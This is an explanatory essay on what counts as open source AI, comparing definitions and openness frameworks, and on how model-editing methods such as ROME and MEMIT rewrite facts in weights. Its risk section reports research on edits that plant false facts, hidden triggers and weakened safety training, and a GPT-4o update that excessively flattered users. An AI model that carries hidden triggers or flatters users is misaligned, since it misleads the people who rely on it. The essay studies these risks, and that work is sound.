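The Open Source Initiative tried to treat the hospital and the company differently. In October 2024 it released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which lets developers withhold training data they have no right to share if they describe it in detail. The hospital's model could therefore count as open source, although the Free Software Foundation would call it nonfree.

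### What version 1.0 requires

The definition requires that people be free to use, study, share and modify a system, and to modify it "for any purpose, including to change its output". According to the Open Source Initiative, participants drafted these words at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa. Taken alone, the wording is broad enough to cover an edited fact, a LoRA correction and perhaps even an output filter, since each changes what a user reads.

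But under the definition, all four freedoms also require access to the preferred form for making modifications, which for machine learning has three parts. The least familiar is data information, a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must explain where all the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, including data that cannot be shared. They must also list any data available publicly or from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

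The other two parts are code and parameters. The code includes everything used to prepare the data and to train and run the model, including the training settings. The parameters are the weights and any similar settings. The Initiative applies the same test to weights released on their own. Developers may call them "Open Source weights" only if they also supply the data information and the code, because the Initiative treats weights as only part of the preferred form.

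The Open Source Initiative requires training code for models, although the older Open Source Definition does not require a program's author to supply a compiler. Its FAQ explains that compilers are standardised and training code is not. The FAQ also describes a skilled person in terms of knowledge, experience and competence, but not money, so a model can pass even if almost nobody could pay to build an equivalent one.

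### Fixing a buggy system

In the same FAQ, the Initiative asks, "How do you fix a buggy AI system?" It answers by listing the software that turned raw data into a training set, the software that trained the system, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that the developer may legally share.

The Initiative does not explain which of these a particular repair needs. Correcting the prime minister's name takes little more than the parameters, while retraining without fraudulent documents takes nearly everything on the list. The Initiative wants developers to supply the whole list in either case, so that outsiders are as able as the original developers to make their own version of the system. In the Debian debate, pabs wanted a similar equal footing but thought it required the data.

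The Open Source Initiative's FAQ is stricter about data than its definition. Under the definition, data information consists of descriptions and lists. The FAQ sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy, change and pass on. They must say where to find public data, which others can inspect while it remains online, and data that others can obtain or buy. For unshareable data, such as personal information, they must give a description detailed enough that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. A company that owns its dataset and prefers to keep it secret would not meet the FAQ's requirements, but it could argue that a thorough description satisfied the definition.

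The exception for unshareable data exists mainly for legal reasons. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that European law lets developers train on copyrighted material but does not give them the right to redistribute it. Patients may also agree to the use of their records in medical AI but not to their publication. Large datasets also inevitably contain some copyrighted works by accident, and the Initiative thinks a model should not lose its open source status when one is found.

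The Initiative argues that open source AI would be a tiny niche if open source developers could train only on open data. That is a good reason to tolerate missing data, but it does not show that people can modify a model equally well without the data. The Initiative says only that practitioners do not necessarily use training data to modify a trained system, though the data are important for studying it.

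In 2024 volunteers tested 13 systems against drafts of the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documentation they needed.

The Initiative has not revised the definition since. It had planned for a committee to suggest changes every quarter, but the site menu on its *ATO 2026* (2026), a page from 1 December, still lists version 1.0. Organised discussion of a successor began only recently. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced small meetings about the definition's future in Raleigh and Barcelona that October, and in November the Initiative reported that it had held the first.

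### How the training data became optional

The Initiative decided what to require partly by asking volunteers to vote. In early 2024 it set up four working groups, each to examine one system: Meta's Llama 2, the research models BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a library for computer vision. It chose the systems for variety. Pythia had a permissive licence, BLOOM had a restrictive one but plenty of published detail, Llama 2 had a restrictive licence and less detail, and OpenCV was not generative AI. Some forum members thought it a waste of time to study Llama 2, which could never qualify under its licence. The Initiative later listed 32 members across the groups. The Llama 2 group included two Meta employees, as well as Zacchiroli and Zhou, both familiar from the Debian debate.

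Members voted on whether people needed each component on a list to use, study, modify or share the system. The organisers added up each component's votes across all four freedoms and all four groups, then compared the total with the average. The forum post *Report on working group recommendations* lists training code, the code that runs the model, the architecture, the parameters and supporting libraries as required, and data-preparation code as "likely required". It lists training datasets, testing datasets, usage documentation and the research paper as "maybe required".

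For the next draft, the organisers required only what ranked "likely required" or higher. When Zacchiroli asked how they would choose the cut-off, they pointed to a large drop in votes at that point in the ranking. In its final account, however, the Initiative says it chose the cut-off arbitrarily, to test a hypothesis.

That September, Sam Johnston, a forum member with an open source AI project, challenged the count. The Open Source Initiative's thread *We heard you* contains both sets of figures for training datasets.

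| Freedom | Initiative's count | Johnston's recount |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use | 1 | 6 |
| Study | 13 | 15 |
| Modify | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 28 |

The difference presumably comes from negative votes. Only members of the Llama 2 group could vote −1 if they thought a component unnecessary. Because the organisers added all the groups' votes together, a −1 about Llama 2 could cancel someone else's vote about BLOOM. Johnston complained in *We heard you* that a lawyer from Meta had voted every time against requiring data. By Johnston's count, though, Zacchiroli had cast more negative votes across all components than the rest of the group combined. Zacchiroli was surprised, and replied that he had consistently voted to require training data for both studying and modifying.

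The Initiative first defended its statistics. Then, in *We heard you*, Nick conceded on its behalf that Johnston's analysis was correct and that the −1 votes should have counted as zero, and apologised. The organisers had dropped negative votes after the Llama 2 group because such votes made voting more complicated. The Initiative later said that it had removed the negative votes, retabulated the rest and got the same results.

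Both sides can find support in the corrected totals. Johnston pointed out that training datasets got 28 votes, while training, validation and testing code, which the Initiative required, got 25. But Johnston's list also has a separate entry for "training code", with 13 votes. If the groups were using different names for much the same thing, the code was well ahead. Johnston also used a clustering algorithm, which sorts the totals into a chosen number of clusters with similar values. Training datasets were in the upper cluster, labelled "yes", when there were two, but in the middle one, "maybe", where the Initiative had put them, when there were three.

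The recount does not change the result for the freedom to modify. Both sides counted six votes for training datasets, and in Johnston's breakdown three came from the BLOOM group, two from OpenCV, one from Llama 2 and none from Pythia. More than half of all the dataset votes concerned the freedom to study, which fits Allbery's argument about auditing better than Zhou's about repair. Still, the votes are poor evidence of what a modification requires. Only two members of the Llama 2 group marked the parameters as necessary for modifying the model, although nobody can fine-tune or edit weights they do not have.

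The Initiative replied in the thread that it had never meant the process to be democratic, and that the split over training data had given it a hypothesis to test. The question was whether obviously closed systems would qualify if developers had to publish their training and data-preparation code but not their data. In the small trial of 2024 none did, and the developers who published that code also published their datasets. The code requirement is therefore a useful stand-in for a data requirement, at least until a company publishes its code and withholds its data to earn the label.

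Zacchiroli thought the argument about votes was mostly a distraction. In his view, the Initiative had made a political decision to leave training data optional, and was entitled to make it. He would have preferred several tiers, or separate labels for "open weight" and "open source", with "open source" reserved for models that come with their training data.

Johnston also polled the forum on the preferred form in which a practitioner would modify a model. *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?* reports that 87% chose the data and 13% the model, but only 15 people answered, so the split was 13 to 2. The respondents had chosen to take part, in a forum where people were already arguing about data, and they had to pick one answer although many developers work with both. The opening post in the thread makes a better case than the poll. It argues that developers keep filtering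 and cleaning the data while building a model and compare the models that result, so they clearly like to modify the data as well.

### Three classes of completeness

A tiered scheme already existed. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides the products of a model's development into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. The working groups had taken their list of components from an early version of the framework. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from LF AI & Data, a group within the Linux Foundation, lists what each class should let people do.

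| Class | What the developer releases | What it lets people do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and the data | Use, modify and redistribute the model; fine-tune it; build products |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing, the test data and supporting tools | Understand the training process; check benchmark claims |
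| I, Open Science Model | Everything in Class II, plus training datasets, data-preparation code, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper | Audit the whole process; reproduce a similar model |

White and colleagues say that Class III includes every component needed to study, modify and redistribute a model. The Initiative disagrees, since it requires training code and data information for the same freedoms. Its definition falls between Class II and Class I because it requires the data-preparation code, which the Framework requires only for Class I, but not every dataset.

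Even Class III requires more than many downloadable models provide. Every required component needs an open licence, so White and colleagues classify BLOOM as "source-available" rather than open. Developers must also release a data card, which gives summary statistics and other details about the dataset, and the optimizer state, if there is one. The training algorithm keeps this state as a record while it adjusts the weights, and it helps others continue training from where the developer stopped.

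Class I requires developers to provide the training datasets, under any licence or none. Johnston, thanking the Initiative for its apology in *We heard you*, recommended this rule as a better compromise than data information. It would help a developer who has published a collection of web pages but cannot license the pages themselves, though not the hospital, which may not publish its records under any terms.

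Although the Framework has three classes, White and colleagues warn against reading them as a gradient of openness. They treat openness as a yes-or-no question that depends on the licence, and use the classes to measure completeness, or how much of the work a developer has released. In 2025 Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, also rejected the idea of a spectrum. He said that Linux and BSD have different kinds of licence but both count as open source, and that an AI system must likewise meet a minimum standard.

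Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who gave a talk on openness in AI in the Initiative's 2023 webinar series, treat openness as a matter of degree. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), they assess models on 14 features, including the weights, training data, code, documentation and licence, marking each as open, partly open or closed. Readers can see from the marks what a developer has withheld. A ranking based on the marks is less informative, because a developer can rise in it by publishing a paper that helps nobody change the model. White and colleagues preferred classes to a calculated index for a related reason, which is that developers can see from a class which essential components they still have to release.

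### Properties, actions and effects

These schemes do not all measure the same kind of thing. Paris, Moon and Guo, in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), examined 98 concepts of openness from many disciplines and argue that discussions of AI should consider a system's properties, the actions it makes possible and the ethical aims behind it. A checklist of released files describes properties, while the freedoms to study and modify are actions. In its preamble, the Initiative also names some of the effects it hopes for, including autonomy and transparency.

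An openness checklist can give a model credit for what makes correcting a fact possible, such as available weights and a permissive licence, but it does not measure how hard the correction is or how well it works. Correcting a name gives a user some control over the model but does not make it more transparent.

Openness can also fail when a licence permits a change that users cannot afford to make. A hospital with one machine, for example, has access to everything needed to retrain Olmo 3 but cannot pay for the training. Cheap editing and fine-tuning reduce this problem, but only for changes they can make well.

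### One model under each scheme

A hypothetical company releases a language model called Heron. Anyone can download the weights and the code that runs them, both under permissive licences, and a hobbyist can correct a fact in the model in an afternoon. The company also publishes a technical report, test results and a document describing the model. It does not publish the training code or any information about the training data.

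| Scheme | Result for Heron | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's minimum | Open source AI | The weights have an open source licence and the accompanying software is open source |
| Free Software Foundation's criteria | Not free | Users do not get the training data or scripts |
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Not open source | Heron lacks data information and training code |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | Heron lacks a data card |
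| Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's index | Partly open | It gets credit for the weights and licence but none for the training data |

Paris, Moon and Guo's distinctions help to explain the disagreement, though they do not settle it. Red Hat's minimum covers what people need to adapt Heron, while the Foundation and the Initiative also want people to be able to rebuild it in some form. The company could probably get Heron into Class III by adding a data card and any optimizer state it had kept, but Heron would still fail the Initiative's definition. Making Heron twice as easy to edit would not change any result in the table.

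## The view that being easy to change should earn no credit

Some people would see nothing wrong with a scheme that gives Heron no credit for being easy to edit. They might argue that customisation does not separate open models from closed ones, since companies that keep their weights private also let customers customise their models. Or they might see easy editing as a hazard that a developer should weigh before releasing a model.

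### What hosted services let customers change

In late 2026 businesses can still pay to fine-tune several hosted models, but seldom the newest. Google made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Its announcements of three newer Gemini 4 models that month list many features, but not tuning. In June, the tunable models listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* included several of Amazon's Nova models and one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but only for current customers (davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

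OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it cut off organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their tuned models will run only until OpenAI shuts down the base models they were built on. It is due to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months after it gave notice. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

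A developer who had tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, whether the money and computing time were wasted. A Google customer described a similar problem in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The customer was running a live service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down in June 2026. At the time of the post, Google offered no Gemini 3 model to tune instead.

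With hosted customisation, the owner decides which models to offer and for how long. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that it tends to cost more and allows fewer kinds of change. A customer typically sends in examples and then uses a tuned model that stays on the owner's computers. Someone with the weights can also run an editing algorithm on them, store them at lower precision so that they fit on a cheaper machine, or remove some of them. A hospital can do all this without sending its patients' records to another company.

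Amazon's list also includes Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta lets people download. If Amazon dropped both Llama and Claude 3 Haiku, customers who had tuned Llama could take their data elsewhere and tune the same model again. Those who had tuned Haiku would have to find another company that offered it, if there was one.

Kapoor and colleagues treat customisation by anyone as a distinctive benefit of open release, mainly because it lets more people decide how a model behaves. The owner of a hosted model alone decides what it may say, but people who build on downloaded weights can set different limits. Their products may also be more varied, so that one flaw is less likely to affect all of them.

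This is a good answer to the claim that hosted models offer the same thing, but it does not make ease of change part of the definition. Kapoor and colleagues define an open model as one with widely available weights, even if the developer publishes no data or code and the licence restricts use. They then list greater customisability among five properties of such models, and treat it as a reason to want them. A supporter of the Open Source Initiative's definition could agree about the benefit and still say that Heron is not open source.

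### Building on a model without power over it

A different objection is that customisation matters less than its supporters think, even when nobody can take it away. Critics of "open" AI argue that extensibility, the ability to build on an existing model, need not give people insight into the model or power over it. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker criticised the term "open" AI at length in *Open (For Business)* (2023). Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, discussed power again in an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit.

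Whittaker sees value in being able to reuse an open model, run it on one's own premises and see what might need tweaking. Signal itself uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that people can blur them. But she says none of this challenges the companies that dominate AI, because their position rests on huge amounts of data, labour and computing infrastructure, and on distribution networks and the ability to set standards.

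Whittaker says much the same about training data. She considers it "very useful" to be able to examine and extend a dataset, but says this does not redistribute power either. Her criticism therefore does not support making the data a condition of openness. Even users of Olmo 3, who get its data and code, depend on somebody being able to pay for training the next one.

Whittaker is partly talking about a different kind of power than Kapoor and colleagues are. A newspaper that corrects the prime minister's name in its own copy of a model has real power over that copy and needs nobody's permission, but it gains no say in what the next model learns or who can afford to train it. Kapoor and colleagues also expect open weights to reduce market concentration, but largely by helping companies compete in the markets for products built on models. That could happen even if the same few companies kept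 training the models.

The two sides are closer on insight. Kapoor and colleagues concede that weights don't reveal where the training data came from or the working conditions behind it, and that some research on bias requires the data.

Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) agrees with Widder, West and Whittaker that openness alone is no "magic bullet", and calls for investment in public digital infrastructure. If these critics are right, a stricter definition of openness would not help much, because it would not provide data centres.

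### The recall problem

People who worry about misuse could hardly accept that customisation is the same in hosted and downloadable models. To them the difference is large, because the owner of a hosted model keeps control over it and the developer of a downloadable one does not.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the website Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues do not report a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, so the example shows only what OpenAI could do about such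 a fault and gives no evidence of how often one occurs.

A developer can ask websites to stop distributing a faulty model, but existing copies will keep working and their owners can pass them on directly, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Publishing a corrected version may not stop misuse either, because, as Seger and colleagues observe, anyone who wants to exploit a flaw has an incentive to refuse the patch. According to *Beyond Release* (2025), developers cite this loss of control over access as a reason to keep parts of a system closed.

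Open release therefore moves the power to edit a model from its maker to its recipients. The maker can still supply safeguards, such as a filter that runs alongside the model, but recipients can switch the filter off.

Central control has drawbacks too, as the GPT-4o case shows. The fault reached users because OpenAI could change the model for them. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept the old version until they chose to replace it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a dispute in which many researchers criticised Anthropic for altering a model's behaviour without informing users. Anthropic reversed course, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

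A company that can withdraw a harmful update can also withdraw a model that people rely on. OpenAI protected users in 2025 by withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, and in January 2027 it will use the same control to end users' tuned versions of the model. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model after its owner retires it.

### How editing could do harm

The recall problem would exist even if nobody altered a downloaded model. In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that editing adds its own danger because the tools are freely available, cheap to run and precise. Some methods need only one example to change a fact and alter only a small share of the weights. Youssef and colleagues review experiments in which researchers used editing to insert false claims, bias and hidden triggers, and to weaken a model's safety training.

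They also worry that such edits are hard to notice. Any improvement in locality will help dishonest editors as well as honest ones, because users have no reason to suspect a model that behaves normally everywhere else.

The danger to other people comes mostly from sharing. Someone who plants a false fact in a private copy misleads nobody else until they publish the copy or something written with it. Anyone can upload an altered model to the main sharing sites, and Youssef and colleagues complain that nobody checks whether the file results from the training its uploader describes. They imagine a model advertised as better at summarising news, which might be better but also contain planted falsehoods. A journalist could then pass these on to readers who do not know that a language model was involved.

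Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker, and reply that researchers have been fixing the side effects quickly. They accept that most people use hosted models such as ChatGPT, but say that journalists and organisations with confidential material often prefer models they can run themselves. They add that an employee could tamper with a hosted model, which is true but is a weak reason to single out open models.

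The remaining objection is that unedited models already contain bias and errors, so editing creates no new kind of risk. Youssef and colleagues respond that many detection methods look for broad patterns, which a model with a few targeted edits may not show. This is their best reply because they identify something that editing makes worse.

Their evidence comes from experiments, though, and does not show how often people publish maliciously edited language models. Casper and colleagues give stronger evidence of harm from a different kind of change. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have adapted thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

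Some of these risks also exist with hosted models, since researchers have used hosted fine-tuning to undo safety training. Open release should therefore be judged by the risk it adds. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that existing studies were not enough to determine this added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Models have become much more capable since then, but in March 2026 Casper and colleagues still called the additional risk unclear.

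### Deciding what is open and deciding what to release

A property can be risky and still be part of what "open" means. Seger and colleagues include the freedom to modify in their definition of open-sourcing. They think some highly capable models will be too dangerous to open-source, "at least initially", partly because of that freedom. They do not propose a safer definition under which those models would count as open, but recommend other ways to get some of the benefits of open-sourcing, such as giving access to selected researchers and auditors.

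Casper and colleagues also treat the hazard mainly as a question of when and how to release a model. They suggest that a developer could give access in stages and watch for problems before publishing the weights. To see which safeguards developers report, they read the documentation for ten popular families of language models released in 2025. Developers mentioned selecting training data for safety for six of the families. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how the model behaved after deliberate tampering, and no developer mentioned a staged release. The developers may have done more than they wrote down, but readers would learn little from these documents about how they weighed the risk.

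On this reading, people can agree about the hazard and still disagree about the definition. Someone may think Heron is fully open and the company should never have released it. Someone else may think releasing it was safe but it isn't open source without its training data.

The two questions overlap when a developer tries to make a release safer by limiting what recipients can change. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but then recipients are no longer free to use the model for whatever purpose they choose, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that malicious users can easily ignore such terms. Developers can avoid this conflict by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because recipients remain free to change the model.

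Youssef and colleagues suggest a more restrictive model, which anyone could run but which would lose its general abilities if edited without a private key. The maker would keep the key or give it only to trusted developers. The researchers admit that this may be hard to build. If it worked, recipients could have the weights and a licence to modify them but still need the maker's help to correct a prime minister's name.

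If ease of change counted for nothing, a model deliberately made hard to edit would be as open as any other with the same files and licence. That is hard to reconcile with the Open Source Definition, which rejects deliberately obscured source code. People who write definitions can reasonably ignore whether an edit takes a minute or an afternoon, but they would have to decide how to treat deliberate barriers to editing.

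## How facts are rewritten in a model's weights

A downloaded model's file contains billions of unlabelled numbers, so someone who wants to correct the prime minister's name will not find the name in it. The developers could not say which numbers to change either. But researchers have found ways to change a single fact by calculating new values for a small part of the weights. Many of these methods start from the idea that a feed-forward step works like a lookup table.

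The best-known algorithms date from 2021 to 2024. Their first results, mostly on models that are now old and small, are outdated, but newer editing algorithms still use the same mathematics.

### A matrix that stores pairs

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United Kingdom", "has as prime minister" and "Keir Starmer". An edit keeps the first two and replaces the third.

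*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* treats each row of the first feed-forward matrix as a separate key with its own value. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a coarser view. They treated the whole list of numbers that reaches the second matrix, called $W$ from here on, as one key $k$ and the whole output as one value $v$, so that

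$$Wk = v$$

When a model reaches the end of the words "United Kingdom", the key $k$ represents the subject, and the matrix $W$ maps it to a value $v$ that represents information about the subject. Other subjects have other keys, but they all go through the same $W$, so changing any number in it can change the values for many subjects. An editor needs a new matrix $W'$ that maps one key to its new value and leaves the values for the other keys almost unchanged.

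### Causal tracing

Every block of the model has its own $W$. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to choose which one to edit. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the first, normal run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, at one word and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation must have carried much of the information about the subject.

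They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token, ten layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points. Doing the same with the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

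They inferred from this that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They chose to edit layer 18, at the centre of the feed-forward effect. For some facts, the decisive word came before the end of the name, such as "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

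### ROME

Meng and colleagues based their editing algorithm, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this. To make a model name Andy Burnham as prime minister, an editor would first find the key for the United Kingdom. They would run the model on short texts that all end with the subject, "United Kingdom", and average the vectors that reach $W$ at the subject's last token to get the key $k_*$. The texts begin with different random words because the vector depends partly on what comes before the subject.

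The editor then looks for a value $v_*$ that would produce the right answer. With the weights frozen, they replace the output of $W$ at that token with a trial vector and adjust the vector, in at most 20 steps, until the model continues "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with Burnham's name. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "The United Kingdom is a", so that the model still treats the United Kingdom as a country. The search uses gradients, so ROME counts as training under the rule that Si and colleagues adopted, even though the weights haven't changed yet.

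The last step changes the weights, with a single formula:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the output the editor wants and the one the matrix $W$ gives now. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys already in use. In principle it is $KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are all the stored keys, but nobody has a list of those, so ROME estimates $C$ from the keys that arise when the model processes a sample of ordinary text.

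The formula comes from a standard problem in algebra. Suppose that $W$ already fits the stored pairs as well as any matrix could, in the sense of having the smallest total squared error. The editor wants the matrix that increases this error least while satisfying $W'k_* = v_*$ exactly. The solution has to satisfy

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

for some column of numbers $\Lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $C^{-1}$ gives the shape of the change, and the requirement that $W'k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$. Because of $C^{-1}$, the change is weaker in directions that many stored keys share and stronger in directions that few of them use.

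The change ROME makes is always one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is called a rank-one matrix. It has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA correction, except that ROME calculates it in one go. The whole edit took about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics processor.

A change this regular can also reveal that someone edited the model. Youssef and colleagues worried that users would not notice malicious edits, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one pattern can help identify the layer that someone edited with ROME. Other editing methods might not leave the same pattern.

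ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle as the subject, and that changing both takes two edits. Someone who corrected the entry for the United Kingdom would still have to edit the one for Burnham, and probably the one for Starmer too.

### A worked example

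Real keys have thousands of numbers, but the formula works in the same way with two. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $C$ would result from a sample in which the key $(1,0)$ came up four times and the key $(0,1)$ once.

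The matrix currently gives $Wk_* = (2,1)$, so the gap is $(0,2)$. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ gives $(0.25, 1)$, and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. The change is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{so}\quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

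Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix would also give the right answer for $k_*$, but it would change the outputs for the other keys differently.

| Key | Output before the edit | After ROME's edit | After an edit that ignores $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, the edited subject | $(2,1)$ | $(2,3)$ | $(2,3)$ |
| $(1,0)$, common | $(2,0)$ | $(2,0.4)$ | $(2,1)$ |
| $(0,1)$, rare | $(0,1)$ | $(0,2.6)$ | $(0,2)$ |

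With $C$, ROME shifts the output for the common key by 0.4 and the output for the rare key by 1.6. Without $C$, both would shift by 1.0. Multiplying each squared shift by the number of times its key occurs and adding the results gives a total disturbance of 3.2 with $C$ and 5 without it. ROME therefore gives more protection to what comes up often in the sample, and may give less to a fact that hardly anyone writes about.

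### Many facts at once

Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store facts, one at a time, and not for maintaining a model. Its successor MEMIT handles thousands of facts together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, put the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and the corresponding gaps in a matrix $R$, and calculated the change as

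$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains how MEMIT differs from ROME. Both algorithms are designed to preserve old pairs and add new ones, but ROME fits the new pair exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error in the new pairs if that reduces the error in the old ones. In the worked example, MEMIT's formula would change the output for $k_*$ to $(2, 2.11)$, well short of the target $(2,3)$, but would shift the output for the common key by only 0.22. An editor can adjust this balance by giving the old keys more or less weight.

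MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it finds the activation that layer 8 should produce, then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current activation and that target. It runs the model again, since the later layers now receive different inputs, and changes layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. This continues until layer 8 closes what is left. In the 2022 experiments, this worked for up to 10,000 facts.

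Editing several facts about the same subject is difficult because the key represents the subject and not the relation. An editor who wants to update both Burnham's job and his address has one key but needs two different values. A later version of MEMIT searches for one value that gives both answers. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that the edited model then repeats the facts in the wording used for the edit but often fails when a user asks an ordinary question.

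They attribute part of the problem to $C$. A question and a statement about the same subject produce slightly different keys, and $C^{-1}$ exaggerates differences in rare directions. In the worked example, rewording a prompt so that the key changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,1.1)$ raises the second number of the output from 3 to 3.26 after ROME's edit, and to 3.2 after the edit that ignores $C$. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model with about 7 billion weights, rewording moved the output by an average of 26.1 units with $C$ and 17.4 without it. A model edited for several facts about one subject could tolerate a shift of only about 23.3 units.

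Liu and colleagues conclude that editors can do without $C$ because keys for different subjects are already nearly at right angles. The average cosine between them was 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The two-number example exaggerates the overlap, since the cosine between its edited and common keys is 0.71. But the average may hide related subjects, such as two countries with a prime minister, whose keys could be much closer. For isolated facts, the tolerance was about 92.9, so the extra movement caused by $C$ should do little harm there.

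### AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit tries to remove the trade-off between old and new facts by restricting where the change can act. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collected keys for 100,000 facts in a matrix $K_0$ and looked for directions that none of those keys use. They then built a projection matrix $P$, which removes everything from a change except the part in the unused directions. If $\Delta$ is the change an editor would like to make, the model gets $\Delta P$ instead, and

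$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = WK_0$$

The stored keys produce exactly the same outputs as before.

Suppose that every stored key in the worked example pointed along $(1,0)$. The second direction would then be free, and an editor could change $W$ to

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This gives $(2,3)$ for the edited key and leaves the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged. AlphaEdit would stop somewhat short of $(2,3)$, because it also penalises large changes. With the original $C$, though, some stored keys use the second direction, so the stored keys leave no direction unused and the strict form of the method could not change the matrix at all.

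Real models are closer to the second case, since their keys rarely leave a direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treated a direction as free if the keys' use of it fell below a threshold of 0.01. The resulting protection is approximate and covers only the kinds of facts in the sample. Because $P$ does not depend on the new facts, an editor can calculate it once and reuse it for every later edit. When edits are made in sequence, AlphaEdit adds a term that protects the facts it has already changed.

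### Editors that need their own training

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) at Stanford had taken a different approach in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. Their method, MEND, trains a second, much smaller set of networks to do the editing. One of their examples was a model that still named Theresa May as Britain's prime minister after Boris Johnson had taken over.

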